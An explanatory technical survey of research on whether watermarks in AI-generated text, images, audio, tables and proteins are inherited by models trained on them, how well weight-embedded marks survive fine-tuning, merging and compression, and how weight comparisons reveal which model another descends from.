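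Paraphrasing the marked text before training leaves the student less of the pattern to learn. Sander and colleagues expected this but did not measure it. The effect should be similar to reducing the share of marked text. Replacing a quarter of the words, as in the earlier example, leaves 42% of the keyed choices intact, so it would remove more than half the signal. Huang and colleagues found only a modest loss when they deleted words or swapped synonyms in 20% to 30% of their marked text. Their mark depends on two words appearing anywhere in the same question, so it survives changes to the neighbouring words.

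Mixing teachers should similarly dilute the watermark, since a test for one provider's watermark counts text with another's as unmarked. If a student learned equally from three watermarked teachers, a third of its data would be marked with each key, still well above the 5% to 10% that sufficed in the fine-tuning experiment. Nobody seems to have tested several watermarked teachers at once.

### Training on marked text is not the same as copying a model

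A very small p-value is strong evidence that text with the provider's watermark reached the student's training data, but it doesn't show how. The student's developer may have queried the provider's chatbot millions of times, or downloaded a public set of instructions that someone else generated with it. The developer may also have hired people who secretly used the chatbot to do their work, or scraped web pages that contained its output.

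Scraping will become a more common explanation for a positive test as marked text accumulates on the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 24% of web pages. If one provider's marked output eventually made up a fifth of that text, it would make up about 5% of a crawl. That share was enough to detect marked training data in a fine-tuned student model with open weights, but it might not be enough after pretraining.

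The test can also miss an exact copy of the provider's model, because someone who obtained the weights could run them without the watermarking software. Identifying such a copy requires a mark in the weights or other evidence of the model's origin.

To narrow down the explanations, a provider can run the same test on other companies' models that trained on web pages from the same period. If those models have a similar tilt, scraping is enough to explain it. The provider could also use a separate key for each large customer, much as Zhang and colleagues used separate keys to tell which of several datasets a student model had trained on.

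Without separate keys, the provider could test the student on two sets of logged answers about the same subjects, one sent to the suspect's account and one sent to other users who never published them. A student that learned the watermark from the web should show roughly the same tilt on both. A much stronger tilt on the answers sent to the suspect would point to distillation, because these tests are far more sensitive to texts that were in the training set. The provider would need to know which accounts the suspect used, and a developer could hide its purchases by buying through others.

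## Testing whether an image generator was trained on watermarked images

Image generators are less predictable than language models, which readily pick up a trace of the watermark in their training text. Some image generators reproduce a watermark from their training pictures almost perfectly, while others show no sign of it, even when every training picture was marked.

### Running the test

The published experiments follow roughly the same plan, with a first model, M1, whose pictures carry a watermark, and a second model, M2, that trains on them:

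1. Generate pictures with M1 and confirm that the detector finds the watermark.
2. Train or fine-tune M2 on these pictures.
3. Generate new pictures with M2, without adding a watermark.
4. Run M1's detector on the new pictures.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a control, a copy of M2 trained on the same pictures without the watermark.

Researchers usually set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked pictures. If it also flags about 1% of M2's pictures, M2 has inherited nothing detectable. A higher rate can be convincing even if it is far below 100%, because the tester can generate as many pictures as needed. The detector would flag about 10 of 1,000 unmarked pictures, so 33 flagged pictures out of 1,000 from M2 would be seven standard deviations above the expected number.

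That reasoning fails if M2's pictures trigger more false alarms than the unmarked pictures used to set the threshold. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HMARK*, ran the control in step 5. Their detector flagged about 6% of the control's 200 pictures and about 3% of 100 pictures from a model they hadn't fine-tuned. With so few pictures, the difference may be chance. But if the true rate for a control were 6%, 33 flagged pictures in 1,000 would be no evidence of inheritance.

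Memorisation can also mislead the tester. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, point out that when a model copies a training picture, it copies the watermark too, which makes inheritance look perfect. They therefore tested M2 at the point in training when its error on unseen pictures was lowest.

### Diffusion models that inherited nothing

The first results for diffusion models were negative. Dubiński, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *Are Watermarks for Diffusion Models Radioactive?*, fine-tuned models on watermarked images and found that none of the watermarks they tested passed to the new models, since detectors did no better than random guessing on those models' output.

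In a longer study, *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), the same group looked for the reason. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as both M1 and M2 and fine-tuned all of M2's main network for ten passes through the data. Three of the watermarks mark M1's output. Stable Signature does so by changing the part of the generator that turns its internal representation into pixels, while Tree-Ring and PRC put a pattern in the initial noise. Each detector found its watermark in 100% of M1's images and in 1% of M2's, the rate expected by chance.

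The fourth watermark, Recipe, is added to M1's own training pictures. It didn't even reach M1's output, where the detection rate was 0.3%. In a more extreme test, Meintz and colleagues fine-tuned M2 on a single marked picture 800 times, and detection rates were still about 1%.

PRC had survived nearly every single edit in Lee and Cho's tests, so a watermark that withstands generative editing can still disappear in training. Editing starts from the marked picture, whereas M2 generates a new picture from noise and can reproduce only what it has learned.

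### Where the watermark gets lost

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, meaning that it trains on compressed pictures. A watermark could disappear at two points:

1. **Compression.** The encoder that turns a picture into latents discards much of the fine detail. Recipe's detection rate fell from 100% to 1% when Meintz and colleagues merely encoded marked pictures and decoded them again.
2. **Training with noise.** The software adds random noise to the latents, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly anything else remains, and the model learns to predict the noise. Large shapes remain recognisable under moderate noise, but a faint pattern may not, so the model has little opportunity to learn it.

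Meintz and colleagues attribute the loss of the Stable Signature, PRC and Tree-Ring watermarks to training with noise. Compression can't explain it, because all three were fully detectable after encoding and decoding. This is mainly an argument by elimination, but diffusion models that work directly on pixels provide some support. When Meintz and colleagues trained one on Stable Diffusion pictures with Tree-Ring watermarks, the detector flagged 80% of the new model's output.

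Recipe also passed from one pixel-space model to the next, dropping only from 82.5% to 82.2%. These models produced pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels, and shrinking pictures to that size removed Stable Signature and PRC before training began.

Working on pixels doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce the watermark, however. Li and colleagues tested Recipe on a pixel-space model for 256-pixel faces, and the detector found the watermark in only about 2% of the pictures. They fine-tuned an existing model, whereas the 82% came from models trained from scratch, which have no earlier training to override.

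### Watermarks that diffusion models do inherit

HMARK, Li and colleagues' own watermark, did much better in the same test. It slightly changes the numbers in the deepest layer of a diffusion network, which represent features such as a person's apparent age or makeup. Every picture with the same secret message gets the same change, so the whole collection shifts slightly in one direction. A model that learns what the collection looks like will learn the shift too.

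After M2 was fine-tuned on 10,000 marked faces, the detector found HMARK in all the pictures M2 generated. It recovered 95% of the bits in an 8-bit message but only 69% in a 32-bit message. Li and colleagues did not test latent diffusion models and say that these may require additional training.

Kociszewski and colleagues showed that latent diffusion models can also inherit a watermark. Their watermarking method, SERUM, mixes one fixed noise pattern into the initial noise of every picture. They generated 5,000 marked pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and fine-tuned other models on them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 77% of pictures from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 97% of those from the fine-tuned SANA, a different latent diffusion model. When they trained only a small set of added weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate was 52%.

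SERUM and Tree-Ring both put their watermark in the initial noise, so their opposite results may come from their detectors. Tree-Ring's detector works backwards from a picture to its initial noise, but M2 starts from its own unmarked noise, so there may be no ring to recover even if M2 has learned some of the ring's visible effects. SERUM's detector is a neural network that looks for the pattern's effects in the latents of the finished picture, regardless of how those effects got there. If this explanation is right, the negative results of 2025 partly reflect how the detectors worked. Nobody seems to have tested it by training a new detector for Tree-Ring.

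### Models that generate pictures as codes

Autoregressive image models generate a picture as a sequence of discrete codes, much as language models generate text. A decoder turns the codes into pixels. Meintz and colleagues' WIAR watermark adapts green lists from text to these codes.

Detection is harder for images than for text because the detector has to convert the image back into codes, and many of these differ from the codes the model generated. For RAR, one of the two model families tested, only about 65% matched.

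Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, faced a more severe version of this problem. Infinity, the model they used, chooses each code from about four billion possibilities, and only 2.4% of the codes came back unchanged. But Infinity generates each code as 32 separate bits, and 77% of the bits did match. They therefore put the watermark in the bits:

1. The green list contains the pairs 01 and 10, so the software favours whichever bit differs from the one before it.
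2. Before Infinity chooses a bit, the software multiplies the odds of the favoured value by about 7.4. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, the favoured value now has a probability of 88%. If Infinity was nearly certain, little changes.
3. The detector converts a finished picture back into bits and counts the green pairs.

About 50% of the pairs are green in an unmarked picture and 57.6% in a marked one. Because a picture contains more than 300,000 pairs, the marked count is about 88 standard deviations above the count expected in an unmarked picture.

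A new model can learn this bias because every BitMark picture repeats the same preference hundreds of thousands of times, whereas green lists for text change with the context. Kerner and colleagues attribute the bias's robustness to its effect on both the rough composition and the fine detail.

Infinity and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were fine-tuned on 1,000 watermarked images. The table gives the results along with those for WIAR, all at a false-positive rate of 1%.

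| Watermark | M1 | M2 | Detected in M1's pictures | Detected in M2's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIAR | VAR, four sizes | The same model | 94–97% | 36–38% |
| WIAR | RAR, four sizes | The same model | 90–94% | 29–36% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Infinity | 100% | 99.7% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% | 98.9% |
| BitMark | Infinity | VAR, four sizes | 100% | 24–26% |
| BitMark | Infinity | RAR, four sizes | 100% | 3–4% |

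The 98.9% for Stable Diffusion shows that training with noise in latent space doesn't always erase a watermark. BitMark and Stable Signature were both fully detectable after Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder had processed a picture, but Stable Diffusion didn't inherit Stable Signature.

The WIAR watermark did not transfer between VAR and RAR, even when Meintz and colleagues trained M2 on a single watermarked image. The two families use different encoders, so an image full of green codes in one looks like an ordinary mixture of codes in the other. Between models of different sizes in the same family, the same single-image test gave detection rates of 93.5% to 100%, though these probably reflect memorisation.

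Kerner and colleagues' inheritance results don't include a control M2 trained on unmarked pictures. This hardly matters for a rate of 99.7%, but it leaves the 3–4% rate for RAR open to doubt. BitMark also has few distinct patterns. Of the six ways to divide the two-bit pairs equally into two lists, only the one described above and its reverse gave a strong signal. If several companies used the method with the same encoder, a positive result might not show whose pictures M2 had trained on.

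### Generated tables

Organisations that can't share medical or financial records sometimes train a model on them and share the artificial table it generates. A recipient could train a second model on that table and pass off the new output as independent data. *RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed to survive this second round of training.

RaMark hides a wave in the relationship between columns. The secret key defines two weighted combinations of the columns, which give each row two values, *u* and *v*. While a diffusion model generates a row, the software nudges it at each step towards the curve

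*v* = sin(2π*ωu*),

where *ω* is a secret frequency. No row has to lie exactly on the curve. The detector groups rows with similar *u*, averages *v* in each group, and measures whether the averages rise and fall at the frequency *ω*. Its score is 1 minus the p-value.

Che and colleagues marked 50 tables of particle-physics data, each with its own key, trained a new generator on each, and tested the generators' output. They measured detection by the probability that a marked table scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. To measure how useful the new tables were, they trained a classifier on each and tested it on real data. For the marked tables before retraining, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.704.

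| New generator | F1 score after retraining | Detection, RaMark | Detection, best of seven other watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.685 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| TabDiff (diffusion) | 0.680 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| CTAB-GAN+ (generative adversarial network) | 0.639 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.605 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Results for a table of house prices were nearly the same. The unmarked tables came directly from a diffusion model, without the second round of training, so the comparison lacks the control in step 5. Retraining alone could have changed the scores.

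Che and colleagues prove that if the distribution of the model's new table is close enough to the marked table's, the wave will probably have nearly the same strength in both. Since useful data normally has to resemble the data it replaces, they conclude that weakening the watermark makes the data less useful.

The proof supports this for ordinary retraining, and in the table the less accurate generators also lost more of the watermark, as expected. But the proof doesn't show that removing the watermark must do damage. Che and colleagues chose settings at which the watermark reduced usefulness by at most one percentage point, so the original distribution without the wave is at least about as useful. Someone who could move the data back towards it would lose nothing. The main obstacle is not knowing the key.

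### When a model inherits a watermark

These results suggest that a model inherits a watermark when the watermark is part of what the model learns to reproduce. RaMark is the clearest example, because its wave is part of the distribution that every new generator is trained to match. BitMark is another example when the model is Infinity, which trains on the bits that carry the bias. VAR and RAR learn their own codes, which retain less of the bias.

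The diffusion results only partly fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion's encoder removes Recipe before training, so M2 can't learn it. PRC makes its noise pattern look random, so M2 may find no pattern shared across the pictures. But Stable Signature puts the same message in every picture and survives the encoder, and M2 still doesn't learn it. So it isn't enough for a watermark to reach the training data in a consistent form. It probably also has to be strong enough that ignoring it would noticeably increase the model's training error.

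*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes deliberately training a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on latents with a watermark embedded directly in them. Both models learned to produce watermarked images, and the watermark was as robust as the original.

A provider can first test this condition, which takes little compute, by passing watermarked images through the encoder and decoder of a widely used open model and running its own detector on the output. If the watermark is gone, a model trained on that encoder's latents will almost certainly not inherit it. If it remains, the provider still has to fine-tune a model to find out whether the watermark is inherited.

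None of the experiments tested SynthID, the watermark Google and OpenAI use. The image studies fine-tuned M2 only on watermarked images, whereas a web crawl would mix them with many unwatermarked ones. For text, a small share of watermarked data was enough for detection in some tests, but there is no comparable figure for images.

### Audio, proteins and video

Audio generators can also inherit watermarks. *LambdaMark* (2026) fine-tuned three of them on marked speech and found the watermark in the output of all three. The watermark was weakest in AudioLDM2, a latent diffusion model that can reshape fine acoustic detail as it generates sound. An earlier method, AudioMarkNet, worked perfectly for one speech model trained on one dataset and failed for every other combination of model and dataset tested.

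Two 2024 studies had already found that music generators can reproduce watermarks from their training data. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* included the necessary control, a model trained on clean music. The model trained on watermarked music produced the watermark more often and more strongly, and the result depended on how well the watermark survived conversion into the model's audio codes. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* found that even a simple, handcrafted echo in the training recordings can carry over into the model's output.

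*MARCO* (2026) extends the test to models that design proteins. It embeds a watermark by biasing each step of generation. Three models with other architectures, fine-tuned on the watermarked structures, reproduced at least 90% of the watermark's bits.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether video generators inherit watermarks from their training data. *VideoShield* (2025) watermarks a video generator's initial noise, much as Tree-Ring does for images, and Stable Diffusion did not inherit the Tree-Ring watermark when trained on images that carried it.

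## Marks in a model's weights after fine-tuning, merging and compression

Models can pick up a watermark from their training data by accident. A developer who releases a model's weights may also want to put a watermark in the weights deliberately, because users can leave out any watermark that depends on the sampling software.

But users change the weights too. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) cites almost 200,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face as evidence of how often people share edited versions. A weight mark therefore has to survive changes by people who may not know it exists.

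### Three ways to build a mark into a model

A model can learn to imitate its own watermarked output. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 7B in two ways. In one, a copy of the model with a sampling watermark generated 640,000 passages, and the model trained on them. In the other, the model read ordinary text, and training moved its word probabilities towards those the watermark would have produced. The quantity to minimise, summed over all positions *t* in the text, is

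KL(*w*(*p*₀) ‖ *p*),

where *p*₀ is the original model's prediction, *w* applies the watermark to it, *p* is the new model's prediction, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Models learn watermarks best when the green lists depend on few preceding tokens. With one preceding token, the median p-value for 200-token passages was 7 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when the sampling software applied the watermark. With two preceding tokens, the learned watermark's median p-value was 0.1, and five times as much training lowered it to 0.012. The watermark also reduced text quality. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model and is usually better when lower, rose from 11.8 to 17.6 with the learned one-token version. Most of that rise came from the watermark itself, since the sampling version had a perplexity of 16.5.

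GaussMark needs no training. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add random noise to a single weight matrix. The noise, *ξ*, is the key, and its entries follow a bell curve with a small standard deviation *σ*. To test a text *y* written in response to a prompt *x*, the detector computes the gradient ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*), which gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the text more likely. It then measures how well that direction matches the key:

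*ψ* = ⟨*ξ*, ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)⟩ / (*σ* ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)‖).

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the double bars mean the gradient's length. The marked model tends to write text that the noise has made more likely, so the text's gradient tends to point towards the key, which makes *ψ* high. For a text unrelated to the key, *ψ* follows a standard bell curve exactly, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. A *ψ* of 2.33 therefore gives a p-value of 0.01. As with many text watermarks, that p-value is exact only when averaged over all possible keys.

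Stable Signature marks images by fine-tuning the decoder of a latent diffusion model until every image it produces contains the same string of bits. A separate network extracts the bits, and the coin-flip formula for image watermarks gives the p-value. When Dao and colleagues tested many signatures, some flagged far more than 1% of unmarked web-page screenshots. The mark should survive fine-tuning of the main network alone, but replacing the decoder removes it.

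### What ordinary changes do to a mark

Gloaguen and colleagues marked the language model Llama 2 7B, changed its weights in several common ways and had each version continue 100 news-like texts by 200 tokens. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Pruning sets some of them to zero. Merging combines the weights of two models, here the marked model and its unmarked original. The last column of the table is for a mark that Christ, Gunn and colleagues describe in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. This mark adds a random number to each token's score in the model's final layer. All detection rates are at a false-positive rate of 5%.

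| Change to the model | Imitated green lists | GaussMark | Random token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantisation, three methods | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the weights, three methods | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Merging, halfway to the original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Merging, 70% of the way to the original | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
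| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 75% | 69% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

Compression does little harm to the mark because quantisation and pruning methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, and this preserves the mark too. Merging dilutes it. For the random token scores, the dilution can be calculated. The added numbers shrink to 71% of their size when the marked model is merged halfway to the original, and to 45% at 70% of the way.

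Fine-tuning does the most damage and does it quickly. Each step on web text used at most 16,384 tokens, so 500 steps used at most about 8 million, a tiny fraction of the model's original training data. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, did less damage. After 2,500 steps on web text, the detector still found the imitated green lists in 52% of the texts.

The results for mathematics overstate how well the watermark survives, because the test texts were news, and someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on both English text and the kind of text used for fine-tuning, with imitated green lists and a false-positive rate of 1%. Fine-tuning on German lowered the detection rate from 99% to 35% in English and to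 14% in German. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered it to 35% in English and 21% in mathematics.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, has the same effect. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) report that after instruction tuning, the detector found imitated green lists in 95% of news-like texts but in only 9% of answers to instructions.

### Why fine-tuning erodes a mark

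Fine-tuning on ordinary text weakens a mark because the mark makes the model's predictions for that text slightly wrong, and training corrects such errors. Suppose that all words are equally likely, a quarter of them are green, and the mark multiplies the odds of a green word by 7.4, as in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. The marked model then gives green words a total probability of 71%, but they make up only 25% of human-written training text. Training adjusts each word's score according to the gap between its predicted probability and how often it actually occurs, so it lowers the scores of green words until the model predicts 25%. The usual training objective includes nothing to counter this.

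Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *OpenMarkX* by fine-tuning a marked model on three kinds of text. Ordinary text erased most of the mark, while watermarked text preserved it. Text generated with the watermark's preferences reversed, which is full of words the watermark normally avoids, also weakened the mark substantially. They conclude that words outside the green list cause most of the loss.

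This also helps explain why fine-tuning on mathematics does less harm to the mark in news text. Mathematical solutions contain few of the contexts found in news stories, so fine-tuning on them corrects few of the predictions that carry the mark in news text.

A model trained on more marked text keeps the mark longer during fine-tuning, up to a point. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to reproduce a green-list watermark, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 81% instead of 48%. It was 91% when the model had learned the watermark from the start of its training. The gains were much smaller after fine-tuning on web text, where the rate rose from 47% to 63% with the additional tokens and to 57% when the watermark was learned from the start. In a further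 test, training on marked predictions for even longer brought no more improvement.

### What newer methods have improved

OpenStamp puts the mark in the unembedding matrix, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Bakshi and colleagues build the change to this matrix from three smaller matrices:

1. The first maps the internal state to a position that reflects the meaning of the text so far.
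2. The second uses this position to choose among a limited number of green lists, often blending several.
3. The third raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists.

The developer multiplies them together and adds the resulting matrix to the original. The mark therefore depends on the text's meaning, as semantic watermarks do, but needs no separate encoder. After a language model paraphrased the text, the detector found the mark in 91% of passages from Llama 2 7B, compared with 60% for imitated green lists.

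The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and unmarked models. The resulting score has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, so it gives no p-value, and the threshold needs calibration. The developer has to keep the unmarked weights private, so the method doesn't work for models whose weights are already public.

To prepare the marked model for merging, Scharff and colleagues temporarily blend it with the unmarked original at each training step, in random proportions, and measure how well the blend imitates the watermark. They then update only the marked model. Before any merging, detection and text quality were about the same as with ordinary imitation training.

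Xue and colleagues' method, OpenMark, trains the detector's pattern together with the model, so the pattern can adapt to what the model can learn. It also estimates which changes to the weights would erase the mark fastest and trains the model to be less sensitive to them.

The next table compares each method with imitated green lists in the same experiment, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The three experiments used different models and settings, so the methods can't be ranked against one another.

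| Method | Change to the model | Text tested | Imitated green lists | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Instruction tuning | News | 95% | 100% |
| OpenStamp | Instruction tuning | Answers to instructions | 9% | 70% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Merging a German and a mathematics version equally | German | 22% | 70% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Merging a German and a mathematics version equally | Mathematics | 8% | 53% |
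| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuning on German | German | 14% | 17% |
| OpenMark | Merging halfway to the original | Web text | 12% | 28% |
| OpenMark | Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | Web text | 20% | 43% |
| OpenMark | Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | Web text | 8% | 17% |

Marks have improved the most at surviving merging. With Scharff and colleagues' training, the merged model had a stronger mark than either of the fine-tuned models it combined. This is probably because an equal merge halves the changes from each fine-tuning but keeps most of the mark the two models share, and the training had taught the model to show the mark even when diluted.

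Detection is still weakest after fine-tuning. OpenMark roughly doubles the detection rate, but only to 17%, which is far too low for checking single 200-token texts. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for edited text, a passage would need about 1,500 tokens for detection to return to OpenMark's original 92%. OpenStamp's 70% on answers to instructions is a large improvement over imitated green lists, but random token scores, a much simpler method, reached 71% in the same test.

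As with image generators, even a weak mark may still identify the model itself if the tester can generate enough output.

### An unremovable mark, under one assumption

Christ and colleagues proved in 2024 that their random token scores are, in a precise sense, unremovable. They define this through a game:

1. The developer draws a secret key, one random number per token with standard deviation *ε*, and adds these numbers to the original token scores.
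2. Another person receives the marked scores and returns a modified version.
3. That person wins if the detector no longer finds the mark and the modified scores are still within a set distance of the original ones. This distance stands in for the loss of quality.

The mark is unremovable if every efficient procedure has only a negligible chance of winning.

The proof assumes that someone trying to remove the mark knows only that the original scores lie somewhere around the marked ones, with every direction equally likely. For a vocabulary of *n* tokens, adding the mark moves the scores by about *ε*√*n*. Removing it without knowing the direction requires a move on the order of *εn*/√(log *n*), which for 50,000 tokens is about 57 times as far, ignoring constant factors. In so many dimensions, a move in an arbitrary direction hardly brings the scores closer to the originals, so the person would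 ruin the model before erasing the mark.

The detector can also work from text alone, by adding up the key's numbers for each distinct token in the text. The proof for this version further assumes that the text is varied and that the other person changes only the token scores.

Christ and colleagues experimented on two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and mainly tested changes made without knowledge of the original. They added more random noise to the token scores and had another language model grade the answers out of 100. Unmarked answers averaged about 60. When the extra noise was as large as the mark's, the detection rate stayed above 80% for *ε* of at least 0.6. With twice as much noise and *ε* = 1, the quality grade fell to zero, but the detector still found the mark in at least half the answers.

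The guarantee is weaker at practical settings than the theory suggests. At *ε* = 0.3, the bound on missed detections becomes meaningful only at about 125 different tokens. The answers were roughly 300 tokens long, but most contained fewer than 100 different tokens.

Christ and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which violates their theorem's assumption about knowledge. Ordinary text reveals which tokens the marked model uses too often, and therefore the direction back to the original model. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on web text for 500 steps cut detection of this mark from 98% to 24%, and the model's output stayed fluent. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover fine-tuning, the most common change people make to open models. Most current open models also have no such added scores in their final layer, so the mark changes their architecture, and others can recognise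 and undo the change.

### Testing a marked model before release

A developer can find out how long a mark is likely to last by making the changes that users will make.

1. **Set the threshold for the actual key.** Use unmarked text from people and from the unmarked model, in every language and subject the test will cover. Xue and colleagues set theirs at 1% on web text and then measured 1.06% on other human text and 1.28% on the unmarked model's output. Gloaguen and colleagues used 5% but consider it too high for practical use.
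2. **Measure the unchanged model.** Record detection at 1% and 0.1%, and compare quality with the unmarked model. Perplexity alone can mislead, because repetitive text scores well, so also report the share of repeated three-token sequences and the results on a few standard benchmarks.
3. **Compress it.** Try 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation with at least two methods each, and prune 20% and 50% of the weights.
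4. **Merge it with the unmarked original**, in proportions from 10% to 90%. This is a cheap stress test because it needs no fine-tuning. In 93% of Scharff and colleagues' comparisons, detection was lower than in a more realistic series of merges with the same share of marked weights. The shortcut fails for TIES, a merging method that keeps the largest changes instead of averaging. There, an equal merge with the original left English detection at 80%, while the realistic series left 32%.
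5. **Fine-tune it on general web text, on instructions and on one specialist subject.** Train all the weights in one run and only a small added set in another. Test after 500 and 2,500 steps, and continue if detection is still falling. Report the number of tokens as well, since 2,500 steps meant about 41 million tokens of web text for Gloaguen and colleagues but 60 million for Bakshi and colleagues.
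6. **Combine the changes.** A typical shared model might be fine-tuned, merged and then quantised to 4 bits.
7. **Test every version on general text and on the subject of its fine-tuning**, with at least 500 outputs for each. At a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 outputs and 4 with 500.
8. **Check that each changed model still does its job.** If detection falls only when the model also becomes useless, the mark has lasted as long as it needed to. If a mathematics version solves more problems than before and the detector finds the mark in 20% of its solutions, most of what people generate with that version will pass as unmarked.

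## Establishing which model another model descends from

A developer who released a model without any mark can still look for its descendants, because copied weights leave their own traces. A model descends from another by weights if someone made it by fine-tuning, merging, pruning or compressing the parent's parameters, and by data if someone trained it separately on the parent's outputs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it inherits weights, not if it just shares an architecture or code.

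Comparing weights can reveal descent by weights but not descent by data, since a student distilled from a teacher's outputs need not contain any of the teacher's parameters. An inherited watermark is evidence of descent by data. Two models can give similar answers because of either kind of descent, or because their developers used similar training data.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little. The weights of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, differ by about 9% from those of its base version. If two models have the same shape and nobody has rearranged their weights, subtracting one set from the other may be enough to show that the models are related.

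Many derived models have a different shape from their parents. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, describes a distance that also works across sizes and tokenizers:

1. Find the tokens that both models' vocabularies contain.
2. For each layer, calculate how strongly it connects each of these tokens with every other. The resulting table doesn't depend on the model's width or on how its internal units are ordered.
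3. Treat each model's tables as a set of directions in a very large space, and measure the angle between the two sets.

The angle between two models is 0 radians if they are identical and close to 1.57, a right angle, if they are unrelated. Deleting 4 of a model's 28 layers should give an angle of arccos √(24/28), or 0.388, which is the value Ritch measured.

The next table gives the median distances for models whose history is documented. It also includes distances from PhyloLM, an older method that compares models by their answers to a set of prompts. The two methods use different scales, so distances are comparable only within a column.

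| Relation between the two models | Distance by weights (Spanner) | Distance by answers (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and parent | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and parent | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 4-bit copy and original | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Parent and model after long further pretraining | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Parent and model after pruning and distillation | 1.565 | 0.44 |
| Distilled student and teacher | 1.568 | 0.99 |
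| Student's base model and the same teacher | 1.568 | 0.80 |
| Independent models from the same company | 1.568 | 0.78 |
| Independent models from different companies | 1.568 | 1.16 |

Comparing weights clearly separates ordinary fine-tunes and merges from unrelated models. In a test on 83 known parent-child pairs, Spanner recognised 82 at a false-positive rate of 1%, while PhyloLM recognised 66%. The unrelated models in this test all came from different companies. Spanner missed only Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning its parent, Llama 3.1 8B, and then distilling.

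Long training can also make the angle large between models that share an origin, so a large angle doesn't rule out common ancestry. Two training runs of the small model Pythia-410M started from the same weights and used nearly the same data. The angle between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end.

A small angle also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Using Spanner's distances, one tree-building method correctly reconstructed 35 of 49 documented families and another reconstructed 40. With PhyloLM, the same methods reconstructed 20 and 19. Upload dates can help establish which model came first, but Hugging Face has recorded them only since March 2022, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025).

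The method is cheap enough to search large collections. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another would take 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting downloads. Other methods examine different properties of the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), for instance, combines the overall strength of the weight matrices with the directions in which they act, to capture both distant relationships and small differences from fine-tuning.

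### Testing whether two models were trained independently

Using a distance to judge whether two models are related requires someone to choose a threshold. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that two models started from separate random weights.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the processing elements inside each layer. This order comes from the random starting weights and has no effect on what the model does. Fine-tuning normally preserves it, so unit 500 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 500 of its parent. In an independently trained model, the unit most similar to the parent's unit 500 could be anywhere in the layer.

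The software pairs the units of one model with those of the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how well the positions of the paired units agree. If a layer had only four units, they could pair up in 24 ways, so the positions would all match by chance one time in 24. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all layers, so the p-value for related models can be extremely small.

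Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the published examples, related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for ordinary software to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

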